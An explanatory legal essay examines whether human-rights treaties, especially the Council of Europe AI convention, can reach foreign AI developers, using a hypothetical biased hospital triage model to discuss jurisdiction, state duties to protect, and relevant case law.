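# Whether Human-Rights Treaties Can Bind Foreign AI Developers

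## Who does a human-rights treaty bind, and how does a foreign model arrive?

In a human-rights treaty, states promise one another to secure certain rights to the people under their authority. The best known are the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 and two United Nations treaties of 1966, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. A state that has ratified such a treaty is a "state party" and must comply with it once it is in force. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, works the same way.

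Companies cannot ratify any of these treaties. This is a problem for artificial intelligence because a small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the models that hospitals, banks and public offices elsewhere use. The state where people use a model or feel its effects (the importing state) has treaty duties towards those people, but the company that built the model (the foreign developer) has its offices, engineers and often its servers in another country (its home state).

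### Treaties bind states, and states bind companies

The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the civil and political covenant, gives the plainest account of what ratifying it involves in *General Comment No. 31* (2004). General comments do not bind states as the covenant does, but they carry weight as guidance. The Committee says the covenant's obligations fall on states and have no direct "horizontal effect", meaning that private parties cannot claim covenant rights directly against each other. A patient therefore cannot sue a software company for breaking the covenant itself. The Committee adds that the covenant does not replace a country's own criminal and civil law.

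Inside the state, the obligation covers everyone who exercises public power, including parliament, courts, ministries and town councils. A government cannot excuse a breach by pointing to another branch, a province or its own constitution.

A state must respect, protect and fulfil human rights, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report to the AI convention (2024). It respects a right when its own officials and institutions do not violate it. It protects a right by acting against private people and companies who would damage it. It fulfils a right by creating the laws, agencies, courts and public knowledge that let people enjoy it in practice, including a remedy when something goes wrong.

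A state's duty to bring its law into line with a treaty is stricter than its duty to protect people from harm by private parties. The Council of Europe describes the first as an obligation of result, meaning that the state chooses its means but must achieve the result. The Human Rights Committee likewise accepts no political, social or economic excuse for failing to give the covenant effect at home. For harm by private parties, the Committee asks whether the state permitted the harm, or failed to take appropriate measures or exercise due diligence to prevent, punish, investigate or redress it. A company can therefore injure someone without the state being in breach, provided the state took reasonable care. With a foreign developer, most of the argument will be about what care was reasonable.

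States have a well-established duty to protect people from harm by others. *The Horizontal Effect of International Human Rights Law* (2018), a study of five UN treaty bodies, found that all five address harm by non-state actors, even though their treaties do not directly bind private parties. The standard they applied differed for individuals, private businesses, and companies to which the state had delegated a public function.

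National law turns the state's treaty duty into a duty on the company. *ICESCR General Comment No 24*, from the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, notes that many domestic laws on non-discrimination, health care and consumer safety already apply directly to businesses, and that in some countries individuals can take a company to court over these rights. The EU AI Act also places duties directly on companies, at the level of the European Union. The General Comment adds that international standards "expect" businesses to respect covenant rights whether or not domestic law exists, which is weaker than obliging them to. If the importing state has no suitable statute, or has one that covers only companies on its own soil, the patient has only that expectation to rely on.

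### Four ways a model enters a country

The Council of Europe's explanatory report divides an AI system's life into eight activities: planning and design, data collection, development (which includes fine-tuning, or further training for a specific task), testing, supply, deployment, operation and monitoring, and retirement. A foreign developer usually does the early activities at home, while the location of the later ones depends on how the model arrives.

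A foreign model may arrive as a service. The developer keeps the model on its own servers, and users send it text and receive answers over the internet. The developer can correct, replace or withdraw the model at any time, sometimes without the user noticing.

A foreign model may arrive inside a local product. For example, a software firm in the importing state might build a record-keeping program that uses a foreign model to read and summarise records. Buyers deal with the local firm and may not know whose model the program uses. The local firm may know very little about how the developer trained the model.

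Some developers publish the model's weights, the trained parameters that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download an "open-weight" model and run it on sufficiently powerful computers without further contact with the developer. The developer cannot recall or repair a downloaded copy.

The last route is easy to overlook because the model never enters the country. A foreign company runs it abroad and sends only its output, such as a credit score, an X-ray reading, or a shortlist of job applicants. Someone in the importing state then acts on that output.

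The table shows whom local authorities can inspect, fine or give orders to in each case. The "deployer" is the company or public body that uses the model in the importing state.

| Route | What crosses the border | Within local reach | Usually out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service run from abroad | Queries out, answers back | The deployer; any local reseller | The developer, its servers and the model |
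| Component in a local product | Access to a model, or a copy of it, inside other software | The product's maker and the deployer | The developer |
| Downloaded weights | The model itself | The deployer, its computers and its copy of the model | The developer, which may have no contract with the deployer |
| Output used locally | A score, report or recommendation | Whoever receives the output and acts on it | The developer and the foreign company running the model |

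These are starting positions. A developer with a subsidiary, staff, a bank account or a data centre in the importing state has something there that the state can act against, however its model arrived. Routes can also combine, as when a local product sends every query to a service abroad.

### A hospital and its triage assistant

Suppose a hospital in a state party uses an AI assistant, built on a foreign company's model, to help with triage. The assistant reads each patient's symptoms, measurements and notes and proposes a place in the queue, which busy nurses mostly accept. It ranks patients of one ethnic group as less urgent than equally ill patients from other groups, so they wait longer, and some get worse while waiting. No one intended this. A single wrong ranking looks like an ordinary misjudgement, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many patients.

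In variant A, the hospital pays under a contract for a service that the developer runs from abroad. The hospital sends patient notes out of the country and receives rankings back. The developer could correct the fault for every customer at once, and a local inspector would need the developer's cooperation to examine the model.

In variant B, the hospital has downloaded an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers. The developer may not know that the hospital exists. An inspector can test this copy for as long as necessary, and the hospital can retrain it or switch it off. The training data, which might explain the fault, are still abroad.

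The state's duty also depends on the hospital's status. If a city owns the hospital, the state must answer for the rankings under its duty to respect rights. If the hospital is a private business, the state's duty is to protect patients from it. A private hospital that treats patients on the state's behalf falls somewhere between, and the treaty bodies address such delegated public functions separately. In all of these cases the foreign developer is a private party, so the state's duty regarding the developer is the duty to protect.

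The Human Rights Committee requires states to protect individuals from discrimination in basic areas of life such as work and housing, and emergency care seems no different. If a patient dies while waiting for care, the right to life also applies. The Committee's *General Comment No. 36* (2019) applies the due-diligence standard to deaths caused by people or entities whose conduct is not the state's own.

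### Jurisdiction: one word, several meanings

Lawyers use "jurisdiction" for at least four things, and the hospital case is very confusing unless they are kept apart.

Treaty jurisdiction is a condition for having treaty rights against a state at all. Under Article 1 of the European Convention, states must secure the listed rights to everyone "within their jurisdiction". The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 1 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a summary of case law by the Court's registry that does not bind the judges, calls this a threshold criterion, without which the Court cannot hold the state responsible. Treaty jurisdiction is mainly territorial, and the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints, applied this literally in two 1983 decisions. A woman in Northern Ireland, whose husband had been murdered in the Republic of Ireland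 and whose brother had been murdered in Northern Ireland, complained that both the United Kingdom and Ireland had failed to protect them. The Commission held that the brother had been within British jurisdiction only and the husband within Irish jurisdiction only.

Jurisdiction depends on the link between the state and the person harmed. The hospital's patients are on the state's territory, so they remain within its jurisdiction even though the computation took place on a server abroad. The server's location may reduce what the state has to do, though. In *Petrović and Others v. Croatia* (2025), three mothers suspected that their newborn babies, whom public hospitals had reported dead, had been abducted. Two of the babies had been transferred to a hospital in Serbia. The Court found that it could still examine what Croatia ought to have done about those two babies, but only as far as Croatia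 could have acted within the limits of its own sovereignty.

The other meanings of jurisdiction concern a state's power over people and conduct. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) describes three. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for certain persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply law to them, chiefly through courts. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel compliance.

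A state's power to prescribe rules can extend well beyond its border, but it usually needs a "genuine connection" to what it wants to regulate. Ryngaert points out that some territorial links may be too weak, such as when a foreign payment merely clears through an American bank account because it is in dollars. Selling a triage service to a hospital (variant A) creates a solid connection, while posting weights on a foreign website, from which a hospital happens to download them (variant B), creates a weaker one. In variant B, the importing state would probably have to rely on the "effects doctrine", which the UN's International Law Commission (2006) describes as jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has a substantial effect within the state's territory. The doctrine is more contested than ordinary territorial jurisdiction, at least in criminal law.

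Patients might also sue the developer in the courts of its home state. In Europe a claimant can generally sue a company where it is domiciled, and the court there may apply the law of the place where the harm happened. Ryngaert gives the example of the litigation in The Hague over Shell's oil spills in Nigeria, in which a Dutch court decided on liability under Nigerian law. The American scholars whose restatement of US law Ryngaert reviews think international law places almost no limits on such civil cases apart from immunities, while Ryngaert thinks a genuine connection may be necessary here too.

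Enforcement is by far the narrowest of these powers. In *The Case of the SS "Lotus"*, decided in 1927 after Turkey had prosecuted a French ship's officer over deaths at sea, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another state" without a rule permitting it. The same judgment left states broadly free to deal at home with acts committed abroad. A court can therefore lawfully rule on foreign conduct even when its state cannot enforce the ruling. The International Law Commission notes that some national courts have upheld their jurisdiction in such circumstances, citing a German case on Holocaust denial online and a French one against Yahoo!.

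The hospital case therefore raises three questions, and the answer to one does not settle the others:

1. What must the importing state do? Treaty law decides this, starting from the patients and asking what reasonable care for them required, whoever built the model.
2. What may it do? This depends on its power to prescribe, and on any other agreements that restrict how it treats foreign companies and their products.
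3. What can it enforce? In both variants it can order the hospital to stop using the assistant. It can seize the model itself only in variant B, and without the home state's help it can make the developer pay only if the developer has something within its borders to lose.

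## What does the Council of Europe AI convention require?

The Council of Europe's AI convention is the first binding international treaty on AI, but it is not yet in force. It would require each party to address the risks that private companies' AI systems pose to human rights, with no exception for foreign companies. Each party would choose how to do this, so the importing state could often meet its duty over the triage assistant by regulating only the hospital, not the developer.

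### Two ratifications out of five

The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of 46 European countries that is separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature in Vilnius. Five signatories, including at least three Council member states, must ratify the convention before it can take effect. Under Article 30, it then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait.

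The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. In October 2026 the Dutch government's Treaty Database, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which the Council of Europe (2026) dates to 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. Bosnia and Herzegovina, a member state, ratified on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's monthly log of treaty actions, *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The November log, whose latest entry is for 9 November, shows no further ratifications. The convention therefore needs three more, at least two of them from member states. Even if all three arrived in December 2026, it could not enter into force before 1 April 2027.

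Those two member states will probably have to come from outside the EU. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) would have the EU join without its 27 members, because the AI Act already covers most of what the convention does. None of the 27 has signed. That leaves 18 other countries, of which 14 have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Ukraine and Switzerland. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) describes a September conference in Zurich where Switzerland's path to ratification was one of the topics.

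Some websites wrongly report that the treaty is already in force. An August 2025 update to Werner's online article *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) gives 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force and lists the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the countries that have ratified it. The United Kingdom and Norway have signed but not ratified it, and France has not signed it.

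The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it. China took no part in the negotiations, and it cannot join until the convention is in force and all the parties agree to invite it. Most of the large developers have their offices in these two countries, and neither is currently bound by the convention.

### Article 3: whose AI activities count?

Article 3(1)(a) requires parties to apply the whole convention to what public authorities, and "private actors acting on their behalf", do with AI. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the drafters meant "public authority" to include any private person who exercises official powers, and acting on an authority's behalf to include working under a contract with one.

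If a city owns the hospital, the hospital's use of the triage assistant falls under 3(1)(a) in both variants. The developer's position is less clear. In variant A it has a contract with a public hospital, and the drafters expressly mentioned "public procurement and contracting", so its work on the service might also fall under 3(1)(a). The legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, reads "on behalf" more narrowly, linking it to the general rules on when a private party's conduct counts as the state's own. Those rules apply when the state has delegated public power to the party, or instructs, directs or controls its conduct. A company that sells the same service to hundreds of hospitals fits that description poorly. Stoyanova accepts that the meaning of "on behalf" is open to dispute. In variant B the developer has no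 contract with anyone in the importing state, so only the hospital's activities could fall under 3(1)(a).

Article 3(1)(b) covers all other private AI activity and requires each party to "address risks and impacts" in a manner that conforms with the convention's object and purpose. The drafters explained that a party must adopt or maintain measures against a risk, not merely acknowledge it. They added that these measures can be administrative or voluntary and need not be legislation.

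Article 3(1)(b) applies regardless of where the company is or where it did the work. A foreign developer's choices affect patients in a private hospital that uses its tool, so the importing state has a duty to address that impact. But the duty concerns the risk rather than the company. A state could address the risk without requiring anything of the developer, for example by ordering every hospital to test triage tools on its own patients.

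### Three declarations

Each party must declare, when it signs or ratifies, how it will meet Article 3(1)(b). It can either apply Chapters II to VI of the convention to private actors or take "other appropriate measures". Chapters II to VI contain the general obligations, the principles, and the rules on remedies, risk management and implementation. A party can amend its declaration at any time, and nothing in the article prevents it from moving to the looser option. The Treaty Database contained three declarations in October 2026.

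| | Norway | Ukraine | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | On signing, September 2024 | On signing, May 2025 | On ratifying, May 2026 |
| Means | Chapters II to VI | "Other appropriate measures" | Chapters II to VI, through the AI Act; other EU law may contribute |
| Private actors concerned | All, without a stated limit | All those outside 3(1)(a) | Those that market, make available or use AI systems in the EU |

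Norway made the broadest promise. If it ratifies on these terms, it will have to secure transparency, accountability and remedies for private AI activities generally, and a Norwegian patient could reasonably argue that this should include the activities of foreign developers. Ukraine promised little beyond what Article 3(1)(b) already requires and did not name the measures it would take.

The EU's declaration covers business done in the EU, so an American company that sells a triage service to a Spanish hospital falls under it even though its engineers and servers are elsewhere. It is less clear whether the declaration covers a developer that posts model weights on a foreign website, or a company that runs its model abroad and sends only the results into the EU. Both cases depend on how far the AI Act reaches. The European Commission proposed that the convention take effect in the EU exclusively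 through the AI Act and other EU law, so a foreign developer is unlikely to face any requirement under the convention that EU law does not already impose.

Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart, because the principles in Chapters II to VI are very general and the drafters accepted almost any kind of measure under either option. The other signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, need not choose until they ratify.

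### How the drafts lost their "AI provider"

The early drafts dealt with companies much more directly. Stoyanova compared the four drafts that the negotiators published. Those of June 2022 and February 2023 defined an "AI provider", an "AI user" and an "AI subject", and would have applied to activities by both public and private actors. They would also have given affected people individual rights, including rights to access records, to have human review, and to know that they were dealing with an AI system. By July 2023 the negotiators had removed all three terms, the direct rules for private actors and the individual rights.

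Each party could have copied a shared definition of a provider's duties into national law, and foreign developers would then have faced roughly the same demands in every country that joined. The definition would not have given any state the power to enforce those demands abroad.

The negotiators kept their positions confidential, so it is hard to establish who wanted the change. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, by Babická and Giacomin of the International Commission of Jurists, a human-rights organisation, cites media reports that the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel wanted to leave the private sector out altogether. If the reports are right, Article 3(1)(b) is a compromise.

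The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, had wanted companies covered since 2020. Its rapporteur on the draft, Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, attended the plenary negotiations but not the closed drafting sessions. Ævarsdóttir (2024) complained in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the drafting group settled the treaty's scope at the last stage, leaving the plenary no time for real debate. The Assembly's legal affairs committee objected that a system of declarations makes the obligations hard to predict, and that treating companies differently contradicts states' existing duty to protect people from private abuses. Because private firms develop and deploy many AI systems, the committee called the result a "significant loophole" and urged every member state to declare that the convention applies to companies in full.

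The closing words of Article 3(1)(b) address the argument about existing duties by barring a party from using its choice of measures to limit its other human-rights obligations. The loophole therefore affects only the duties the convention adds, and a state that chooses the looser option still owes its residents whatever the older treaties require. The complaint about predictability remains, because a developer that sells to ten parties cannot tell from the convention what any of them will expect of it.

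Before the negotiations, an expert committee wrote the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020), which, as Stoyanova reports, identified four gaps in existing law. These were the cross-border nature of the harm AI can do, the lack of concrete obligations, the lack of principles specific to AI, and harm to society as a whole. Stoyanova finds that most of the treaty's provisions concern concrete obligations and AI principles. The cross-border gap got much less attention.

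The study also explained the appeal of a "framework" convention, which sets out broad principles and leaves the parties to implement them. Detailed rules might come too early, rigid rules might obstruct innovation, and states would join a framework more readily. These are fair reasons, but the choice meant that the parties never had to agree on what a developer in one country owes a patient in another.

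### What the main articles would demand for a foreign model

Under Article 1(2), a party must do more when the potential harm is more severe or more likely. A wrong place in an emergency queue can kill someone, so the triage assistant would rank high, whoever built it. The party must "adopt or maintain" measures, so its existing laws may be enough. For a foreign model, the test should be whether those laws reach someone who can correct the fault. That could be the hospital in variant B, but it is only the developer in variant A.

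Article 4 requires parties to take measures to ensure that AI activities are consistent with their existing human-rights obligations. These activities include design and data collection, which a foreign developer does in its own country. But the drafters did not intend to create new human-rights obligations, so Article 4 does not require a European state to do more about a foreign developer than its existing duty to protect does. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, parties do have to check whether their existing rules and institutions can still cope with AI. A state whose discrimination law covers only companies on its own territory should discover this gap when it checks.

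Article 9 covers accountability for harm. The drafters wanted authorities to be able to trace an adverse impact to particular people or organisations, under rules that cover everyone responsible for the system, public or private. If biased training data caused the false rankings, a law that covers only the hospital would leave out the party most responsible. But the drafters also listed placing obligations on operators as an acceptable means, so a government could argue that it has met Article 9 by making hospitals answer for any model they choose. In variant B, the government may have no better option.

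Article 14, on remedies, is more specific. Where an AI system could significantly affect human rights, the party must take measures to have the relevant information documented and given to the authorised bodies. Affected people must receive enough of it to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed", and be able to complain to a competent authority. The nurses mostly accept the assistant's proposals, so it surely informs their decisions substantially. But the developer of a foreign model has most of the information, including the training data and the known weaknesses. The importing state could require the hospital to obtain this documentation before it buys the service. The developer may reply that the material is a trade secret, and the drafters told parties to balance transparency against such interests.

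Article 16 is probably the most useful article for a foreign model, because much of it can be done where the model is used. Parties must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks throughout a system's life. These include monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before first use and after significant changes. The drafters suggested that independent auditors might get access to parts of a system. In the triage example, a hospital can test for ethnic bias without the developer's help by giving the assistant matched cases that differ only in the patient's ethnicity. Repeating the test is harder in variant A, because the developer can change the model without the hospital noticing. The state would need a rule requiring someone to report changes, and the obvious choice is the hospital, through its contract.

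Under Article 16(4), each party must also assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses it considers incompatible with human rights. The Assembly's committee had asked that parties be required to set up mechanisms for such bans, but the final text requires only the assessment.

Article 25 is the only one of these provisions that concerns the home state directly. Parties must co-operate in realising the convention's purpose and must, "as appropriate", exchange information about AI with significant effects on human rights, including risks that have arisen in the private sector. If both states were parties, the importing state could expect to hear about a fault that the home state's regulators had found. It could not use Article 25 to have the home state collect a fine or order the developer to open its records, because the article contains no procedure for either. A home state that is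 not a party has no duty to co-operate, though the parties may involve it in exchanges of information.

### Models still in development abroad

Article 3(3) exempts research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention therefore does not require any party to supervise the developer while it trains the triage model in its own laboratory. Even the home state would have no such duty if it had ratified. The exemption would end if the developer began a trial on real patients.

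Babická and Giacomin object that this removes any early check, so developers may produce systems that violate human rights by default. They point out that the original draft applied to design and development. Two paragraphs of the Council of Europe's explanatory report soften the exemption. Under paragraph 33, exempt research must still comply with existing human-rights law, domestic law and the ethical standards of science. Under paragraph 34, a system that reaches users as a result of such research must in principle comply with the convention, including in its design and development.

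Under paragraph 34, once the hospital starts using the assistant, the developer's earlier choices abroad, such as whose medical records to train on, become the importing state's concern. The state cannot undo those choices, but it can keep the system out of use until the hospital or the developer produces evidence about them, and Articles 14 and 16 give it reasons to ask. The explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, so a party could contest this reading, though it fits the convention's aim of covering the whole life of a system.

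Article 3(3) does not specify to whom a system must be available for the research exemption to end. If a developer releases a model only to customers at home, the exemption has presumably ended, but a state whose residents cannot use the model may have no impact to address. If the developer uses the model only inside the company, whether the exemption still applies is open to argument. Article 25 requires parties to share information about risks that arise "in research contexts", even when the research is exempt. A home state that has joined the convention and learns of a dangerous fault in an unreleased model should therefore consider warning the other parties.

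### Binding but loose

One reason to take these duties seriously is that they are binding. The drafters wrote that Article 3(1)(b) binds every party, whatever measures it chooses. No party can avoid it by making a reservation, because the convention permits only one, for federal states whose constituent states control some of the matters the convention covers.

Stoyanova argues that general wording need not mean weak obligations. Many of the EU AI Act's requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems, and a company can avoid that label by showing, for instance, that its system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The convention has no such categories and covers any AI system that could interfere with human rights, so the triage developer would gain nothing by arguing that its assistant merely prepares a nurse's decision.

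Critics reply that a duty is easy to satisfy if it doesn't specify what states must do. Babická and Giacomin note that neither the convention nor its explanatory report clarifies what "other appropriate measures" are. Since voluntary measures count, a government might try to show compliance by pointing to a code of conduct that the foreign developer signed elsewhere. Stoyanova partly agrees. She thinks Article 4 fails to make existing obligations more concrete, and she finds it confusing that the drafters called it an obligation of result. If the result is the prevention of harm, no state could comply, because harm happens constantly, whereas the duty to protect requires only reasonable care. She also criticises Article 14 for requiring information only about systems that significantly affect rights, when human-rights law requires a remedy for smaller interferences too.

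The critics have the stronger argument about foreign developers. A party that had taken no measures on private AI would clearly be in breach, but it would be very hard to fault one that had a discrimination law, a complaints office and some published guidance, even if none of these had ever affected a company abroad.

The follow-up mechanism is unlikely to change that quickly. Each party must report on how it applies Article 3(1) within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The reports go to the Conference of the Parties, a body of government representatives that can recommend interpretations and propose amendments. Its recommendations are not binding, although parties should take them into account in good faith. The European Commission wants the EU to have 27 votes there, one for each member state. If the treaty started with the EU and four other parties with one vote each,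 the EU could outvote them all, and its reading of 3(1)(b) would probably prevail. But the parties must adopt the voting rules by consensus, so the others could refuse.

Parties must settle disagreements about the convention by negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention has no court, and the Conference does not hear complaints from individuals. Article 26 requires each party to have an independent oversight body with adequate powers, expertise and resources. The first draft went further, envisaging supervisory authorities whose procedures could lead to a ban on a system.

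A patient who waited too long because of the triage assistant would therefore have to rely on national authorities and courts, and then on the European Court of Human Rights. That court applies the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights, not the AI convention, but Stoyanova expects the AI convention's principles to help it interpret the older rights when a decision depends on an AI system.

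## Must a state protect its residents from a model built abroad?

A state must protect its residents from a model built abroad, but only as far as reasonable care requires. The patients in the triage example are within the importing state's jurisdiction, so their complaint would be about what their own government did or failed to do at home, such as having no rule on testing triage software or ignoring doctors who reported a problem. This argument is much easier to make than one that relies on a state's duties to people in other countries.

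### Cases about private wrongdoers

The European Court of Human Rights developed the duty to protect in cases unrelated to foreign companies. In *X and Y v. the Netherlands* (1985), a man had sexually assaulted a sixteen-year-old girl with a mental disability who lived in a private care home. Dutch law required a victim of that age to lodge the criminal complaint herself. Her disability prevented this, and the authorities would not accept a complaint from her father. The government argued that she could still sue for damages, but the Court considered this inadequate for such a serious attack. It held that the gap in Dutch criminal law breached Article 8 of the European Convention, the right to respect for private life.

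*K.U. v. Finland* (2008) applied the same idea to the internet. In 1999 someone placed a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a twelve-year-old boy. The police asked the internet provider who had posted it, but the provider refused, citing confidentiality, and the Finnish courts found no law that let them order it to answer. The Court ruled against Finland, reasoning that the risk of such abuse was already well known in 1999 and that Finland should have had rules balancing users' confidentiality against the protection of victims. A foreign developer that refuses to disclose how its model ranks patients puts a state in a similar position, except that the Finnish provider was in Finland, where courts could have compelled it to answer if the law had allowed it.

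In *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), a teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil shot and wounded the boy and killed his father. The family complained that the police had ignored the warning signs, so the case concerned a failure to act rather than a missing law. The Court held that a state breaches the right to life if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person from someone else's crime, and failed to take measures within their powers that might reasonably have been expected to avoid it. The duty must not impose an "impossible or disproportionate burden". The family lost on this point because the judges did not think the police should have recognised such a risk at any decisive stage.

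Lawyers call the duty in *Osman* operational because it requires officials to protect a particular person in danger. The duty in *X and Y* and *K.U.* is a framework duty, which requires the state to have laws and procedures that work. The framework duty fits most AI harms better because, for example, nobody can name in advance the patients whom a biased program will push down the queue.

Under *Lopes de Sousa Fernandes v. Portugal* (2017), the leading case on hospitals, the state must have rules that oblige public and private hospitals to protect patients' lives, and must make sure the rules work in practice. A structural fault that deprives patients of emergency treatment can put the state in breach if the authorities knew or ought to have known about it, but a doctor's error of judgement alone does not. A single wrong ranking by the triage assistant would probably count as an error of judgement,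 but the same error across thousands of patients looks structural.

### The UN bodies and the International Court of Justice

The UN treaty bodies take a similar approach. Under General Comment 31, whose due-diligence test covers private companies, a state's failure to investigate an alleged violation may itself be a separate breach. Under General Comment 36, states must protect people from being killed by corporations operating on their territory, expressly including foreign ones. It is debatable whether a developer "operates" in a country when it only answers queries from a server abroad. The hospital that acts on the answers certainly does, so the patients are protected at least through the state's duty to regulate the hospital.

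In General Comment 25 (2021), on the digital environment, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child asks states to require companies to carry out child-rights due diligence, including published impact assessments. It also recognises that children may struggle to get a remedy from a company with global operations. Before any hospital buys a triage model, a health ministry could rely on this guidance to demand evidence of how the model ranks children, wherever the developer is based.

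In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, said a state is responsible for its own lack of due diligence, for example if it fails to pass the laws needed to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction. The state is not responsible for a company's emissions as if they were its own. How much diligence a state owes depends partly on its capabilities and the available science.

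The opinion is not binding and concerned climate, but its phrase "under its jurisdiction" would matter for AI. The hospital is under the importing state's jurisdiction, while the developer is under its home state's. The opinion therefore gives good support to a duty to regulate how hospitals use foreign models, but much less to a duty to regulate how a company abroad trains them.

### Swiss pensioners and imported emissions

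The closest precedent on imports is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of older Swiss women and four individual women complained that Switzerland was exposing them to dangerous heatwaves by doing too little about climate change. During the proceedings they raised "embedded emissions", the greenhouse gases released abroad in making goods that Switzerland imports. An estimate accepted by the Swiss authorities put these at 70% of the country's greenhouse-gas footprint in 2015.

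The Swiss government objected that emissions abroad were outside its jurisdiction. It argued that it had no direct control over the sources and that, under earlier case law, the ability to act does not by itself give a state jurisdiction. It added that the Paris Agreement makes each state responsible for emissions on its own territory. The women replied that they were not asking Switzerland to act abroad or to protect anyone there.

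The Court rejected the objection. All the applicants lived in Switzerland, so the complaint raised "no genuine issue of jurisdiction". The judges treated whether Switzerland was responsible for the effects of these emissions on the women's rights as a question for the merits, the part of a judgment that decides whether the state broke the treaty.

On the merits, the Court found a breach of Article 8 by sixteen votes to one. Switzerland had not quantified its national emission limits, through a carbon budget or otherwise, and had missed its earlier targets. It is less clear how much the imports contributed to this finding. Bähr (2025), a lawyer for the women, reads the judgment as requiring Switzerland to take imported emissions into account. According to Columbia Law School's *International Trade and Embedded Emissions after KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), a state may be responsible if it fails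 to address emissions made abroad to meet its own demand for goods. A version of this argument on Verfassungsblog, *International Trade and “Embedded Emissions” after KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), concludes that Switzerland apparently needs a climate-oriented trade policy, though the Court ordered no trade measure.

On the same day, in *Duarte Agostinho*, the Court refused to let young people in Portugal sue 32 other states over their emissions. *European Human Rights Grow Teeth* (2024), a commentary by the environmental organisation Germanwatch, finds some tension between the two rulings. They are consistent, though, if a state's duty depends on where the victims are rather than where the harm begins.

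### Are imported models like imported emissions?

A patient could use the Court's reasoning on jurisdiction almost unchanged, because it rests on the ordinary rule that a state is accountable to the people on its territory, not on anything specific to climate. The link between cause and harm is also much more direct for a model. Gases from a foreign factory mix in the atmosphere with emissions from everywhere else, whereas the triage model ranks particular patients in a hospital that chose to use it.

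The reasoning on responsibility is harder to apply to software. The Court said that climate change needed its own approach, so a government could argue that the rest of the judgment has little to do with software. The judges could also measure Swiss policy against an agreed temperature goal, a large body of science and Switzerland's own targets, whereas no treaty sets an acceptable error rate for triage software.

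A state may also know less about foreign models than Switzerland knew about its imported emissions, which its own environment office had counted. A health ministry may not even have a list of the models its hospitals use, especially when a model is hidden inside a local product.

*KlimaSeniorinnen* therefore settles whether the importing state owes its patients any protection, but not how much. To decide how much, a court would probably turn to *Osman* and the hospital cases.

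### Knowledge, causation and a reasonable burden

According to Stoyanova, whether a state has breached its duty to protect depends on causation, reasonableness and the state's knowledge of the risk. Each limits what a patient can demand.

In a 2020 ruling that the European Court quotes in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Norwegian Supreme Court rejected environmental groups' argument that oil licences in the Barents Sea endangered lives. The judges found that the risk was not "real and immediate", because it was uncertain whether the licences would lead to emissions at all and any effect on the climate lay in the more distant future. A court would probably reject a complaint that a new model might one day harm patients for the same reasons.

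A fault that is already delaying treatment is another matter, because ignorance is no defence if the state ought to have known. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2019 that a program widely used in American health care underestimated how ill Black patients were. After that, a health ministry could hardly say that ethnic bias in medical software was unforeseeable. It could still say that it did not know about the fault in this particular assistant, which is a reasonable defence to an operational claim but a weak one to the complaint that it never required anyone to check.

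Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the right to life, combined with the precautionary principle, obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. Under that principle, scientific uncertainty does not justify delay in preventing serious and irreversible harm. Their approach would require states to act with less knowledge of the risk, though they concede that the principle's exact legal scope remains disputed. The principle seems more useful for the framework duty, where a state can require tests without knowing what they will find, than for *Osman*, which requires a real and immediate risk.

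Under the European Court's case law, a victim can establish causation by showing that reasonable measures had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm, even if she cannot prove that they would have prevented it. A patient who waited four hours could point to a simple test that would probably have exposed the bias. She would not have to prove that a correct ranking would have saved her from injury. A government might respond that nurses made the final decision, but this response is weak if the hospital's own records show that they accepted nearly every proposal.

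Stoyanova notes that a state may escape liability even for a harm it foresaw and could have prevented, if prevention would have damaged other legitimate interests. Hospitals use triage software because they are short of staff, and switching it off might lengthen the wait for everyone. A government that kept a flawed assistant running for two weeks while nurses checked each ranking might well have acted reasonably. Two years of the same arrangement would be much harder to defend.

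States also have a margin of appreciation, the European Court's term for the discretion it leaves to national authorities. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* the Court gave states little discretion over whether to pursue serious climate goals, but wide discretion over how. National courts have differed on how far they will review climate policy. In the *Urgenda* case, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to cut emissions to at least 25% below 1990 levels by 2020, and left the government to decide how. An English judge dismissed a climate claim in 2021 because Britain already had a climate statute and policies under it, and because the court lacked the expertise to second-guess them.

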